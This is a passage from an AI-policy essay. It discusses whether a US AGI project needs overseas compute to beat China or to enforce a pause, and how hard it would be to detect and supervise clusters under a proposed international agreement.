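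If a host state shut down the machines instead, the labs could serve many of that country's users from the United States, since most uses of AI can probably tolerate a slightly slower response. Customers whose data must stay in the country would lose access, and the host government would have to answer to them. A shutdown would therefore hurt the host too, though some governments might accept that harm during a serious dispute.

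### Winning a race or halting one

A project that aims to beat China can do without a lot of overseas compute. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute on its own soil as China has, so the project would have a big hardware advantage even without any compute abroad. It could waste that advantage through poor security or bad management, but a few more clusters in Norway or Abu Dhabi would not prevent that.

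A project that wants to get ahead and then slow down for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, is less able to do without the compute it cannot reach. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that much of the benefit of an international project would come from having a monopoly on AGI development. With a monopoly, the project could pause without anyone overtaking it. The length of a safe pause would depend on what outsiders could do during it. A host state that had to train a frontier model from scratch on one gigawatt in 2028 might need more than a year. China, with about a tenth of the world's compute and experienced labs of its own, would probably limit the pause to much less than that.

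Halting all other frontier work requires control over nearly every large cluster in the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would place clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips under supervision and ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach that limit, while the first two buildings of Stargate UAE would take a little over an hour on the same assumptions.

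The power to deny the use of compute is enough for a halt, but someone still has to find the machines and check that they stay idle. According to the draft's commentary, clusters of more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000, but clusters below 100 would be very difficult to find. American-owned sites abroad would be among the easier to deal with, because the US government knows the owners and can order them to stop. The 13% to 19% of world compute that is abroad and foreign-owned, most of it in China, would be much harder, and merging the American labs would not bring any of it under US control.
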